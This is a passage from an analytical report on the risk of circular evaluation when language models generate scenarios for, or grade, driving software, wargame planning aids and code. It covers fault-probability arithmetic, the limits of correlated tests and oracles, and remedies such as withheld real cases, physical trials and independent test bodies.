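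LLM-attacker paired a language model with a small driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the simulator they share is a more obvious concern than shared training. The language-model results apply more directly when a language model grades the test, or when the car's own software is built on a language or vision-language model.

In combat simulation, the clearest risk arises when a language model plays the opponent in a test of a language-model planning aid. If both run on the same base model, the opponent may never try a manoeuvre that the aid doesn't predict, and the aid will look better than it would against a human enemy. The Chinese wargame agents described earlier largely avoid this problem because they played mostly against conventional programs. A test centre would find the problem hard to detect afterwards because it has no real battles to compare the results with.

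Knight and Leveson's experiment shows that two systems can fail in the same way even when separate teams built them. The program they used was missile defence software, but that does not make their failure rates applicable to weapons testing today.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

A generator that shares many assumptions with the system it tests can still find real failures. In a closed-road test of a ScenGE scenario, a real vehicle failed to react in time to an emerging pedestrian. That failure is valid regardless of the generator's training data.

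Testers can also trace a failure to its cause. *Txt2Sce* (2025) uses DeepSeek to turn accident reports into scenario files, runs the driving software Autoware in them, and tests whether the unexpected behaviour helps developers locate concrete defects. If a developer finds and corrects a faulty rule and the crash disappears, the evidence that the old software was defective no longer depends on DeepSeek.

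A tester must check that a reported failure comes from a possible scene, that the oracle is right, and that the failure recurs when someone repeats the run. But the tester can do this for a single case without knowing what else the generator might have produced.

A pass depends on everything the generator left out. Let f be the probability that the system has a certain fault, and d the probability that the test would reveal it. If a system without the fault always passes, then

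P(fault | pass) = f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + 1 − f].

With f = 20% and the two generators from the coverage example, a pass lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to 4.8% when d = 0.8, but only to 14.9% when d = 0.3. The tester sees the same pass and the same 80% coverage in both cases. A confirmed failure would establish the fault with either generator.

Running more cases from the same generator helps less than one might expect. Ma and colleagues use the idea of an effective number of tests,

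n_eff ≈ n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between the tests' chances of catching an error. If each test has probability p of catching it, the detection rate is about 1 − (1 − p)^n_eff. With p = 0.1, fifty independent tests would catch the error 99.5% of the time. With ρ = 0.1, fifty tests are worth about 8.5, and they catch it 59% of the time. A thousand tests raise that to 65%, and no number of further tests takes it much higher. Detection rates in the team's experiments levelled off below 100% in the same way.

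Adding a second oracle has a similar limit. Two oracles that each miss one failure in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their errors were independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

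### Remedies

Several Chinese teams have taken steps that reduce circularity, although they often had other reasons for them.

| Remedy | Use in the Chinese work |
|---|---|
| Withheld real cases | Mei and colleagues tested on 100 recorded scenes not used to train the policies; Yang and colleagues checked images on 150 validation scenes |
| Physical trials | ScenGE's closed-road runs; Xiaomi's real-vehicle tests |
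| Different model families | Zhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade answers from a ChatGLM model; in WGSR-Bench, a Qwen model graded plans from other companies' models |
| Rule-based oracles | Zhu and colleagues' scoring program; DriveArena's collision detection |
| Human review | Zhu and colleagues screened out invented reports; engineers rated scenarios for Chen and colleagues; drivers rated ScenGE's videos |
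| Separate test bodies | Scenarios engineering proposes third-party certificates; use with generated scenarios is unconfirmed |

Real cases withheld from training are the best remedy for missing hazards, because they come from outside the generator. A tester could collect ten types of failure from road trials and check how many the generator includes. If the generator covers 80% of all failure types, it should include six or more of the ten about 97% of the time. If it covers only 30%, it should do so about 5% of the time. Even a small collection can therefore expose a serious gap, though road trials find common hazards more readily than rare ones. Developers must also keep the cases out of training and replace any they have used to fix the system.

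Human mistakes improved the code tests in a similar way. Ma and colleagues gave a language model correct and incorrect programs written by people and had it design tests from both. Its tests caught 90.6% of wrong programs on average, but caught every known wrong program for only 32.6% of the problems. Anyone who uses this method should keep the mistakes that guide the generator separate from those used to score it.

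Physical trials correct errors in the simulator but not omissions in the list of hazards. ScenGE's road runs confirmed two hazards that the generator had proposed, but could not have revealed one it had not proposed. Some trials should therefore use situations that people chose without using the generator.

Using a different model family is easy but probably removes only a small part of the problem. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to models' rate of identical errors on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, where the average rates were 42.3% and 60.0%. Voting can also be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. Models that answered a question wrongly picked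 the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Several models may be more useful for proposing hazards than for voting on them, because one proposal is enough to get a hazard into the test. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but 15 random guessers would do about as well if each question had four options. A pooled list of hazards will likewise contain many useless proposals, so someone has to check the list by other means.

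Rule-based oracles keep a grader's preferences out of the verdict. The Jilin program calculates the time to collision, the distance to the other vehicle and three measures of braking comfort, so it would give the same score whichever model wrote the scenario. But none of these measures would detect a car running a red light on an empty road, so the choice of rules still involves an assumption about which failures matter.

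Language models are not yet a dependable source of those rules. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models inputs known to trigger faults, along with a description of the correct behaviour, but the corrected tests still detected at most about 30% of the faults. Since the models already had the right inputs, the remaining difficulty was mostly stating what should happen. The study used faults in model-written code, which may differ from ordinary defects, and concludes that people still have to validate the oracle.

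Human review works best when reviewers write down the hazards and pass conditions before they see the model's output. Reviewers who only watch finished scenarios can spot an impossible pedestrian but are much less likely to notice that a whole type of hazard is missing. People also share blind spots, as the forgotten 180-degree angle shows, so a group with varied experience is better. Police officers and lorry drivers might list hazards that simulation engineers overlook.

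A separate test body has less reason to want the system to pass. The study by Chen and colleagues lacked this separation because Saimo's own engineers did the evaluation. But even a separate body will miss the same seven failures if it licenses the developer's generator or tests with the developer's scenario library. It needs its own source of cases, such as accident records and road failures from several manufacturers, and should keep some of the cases secret.
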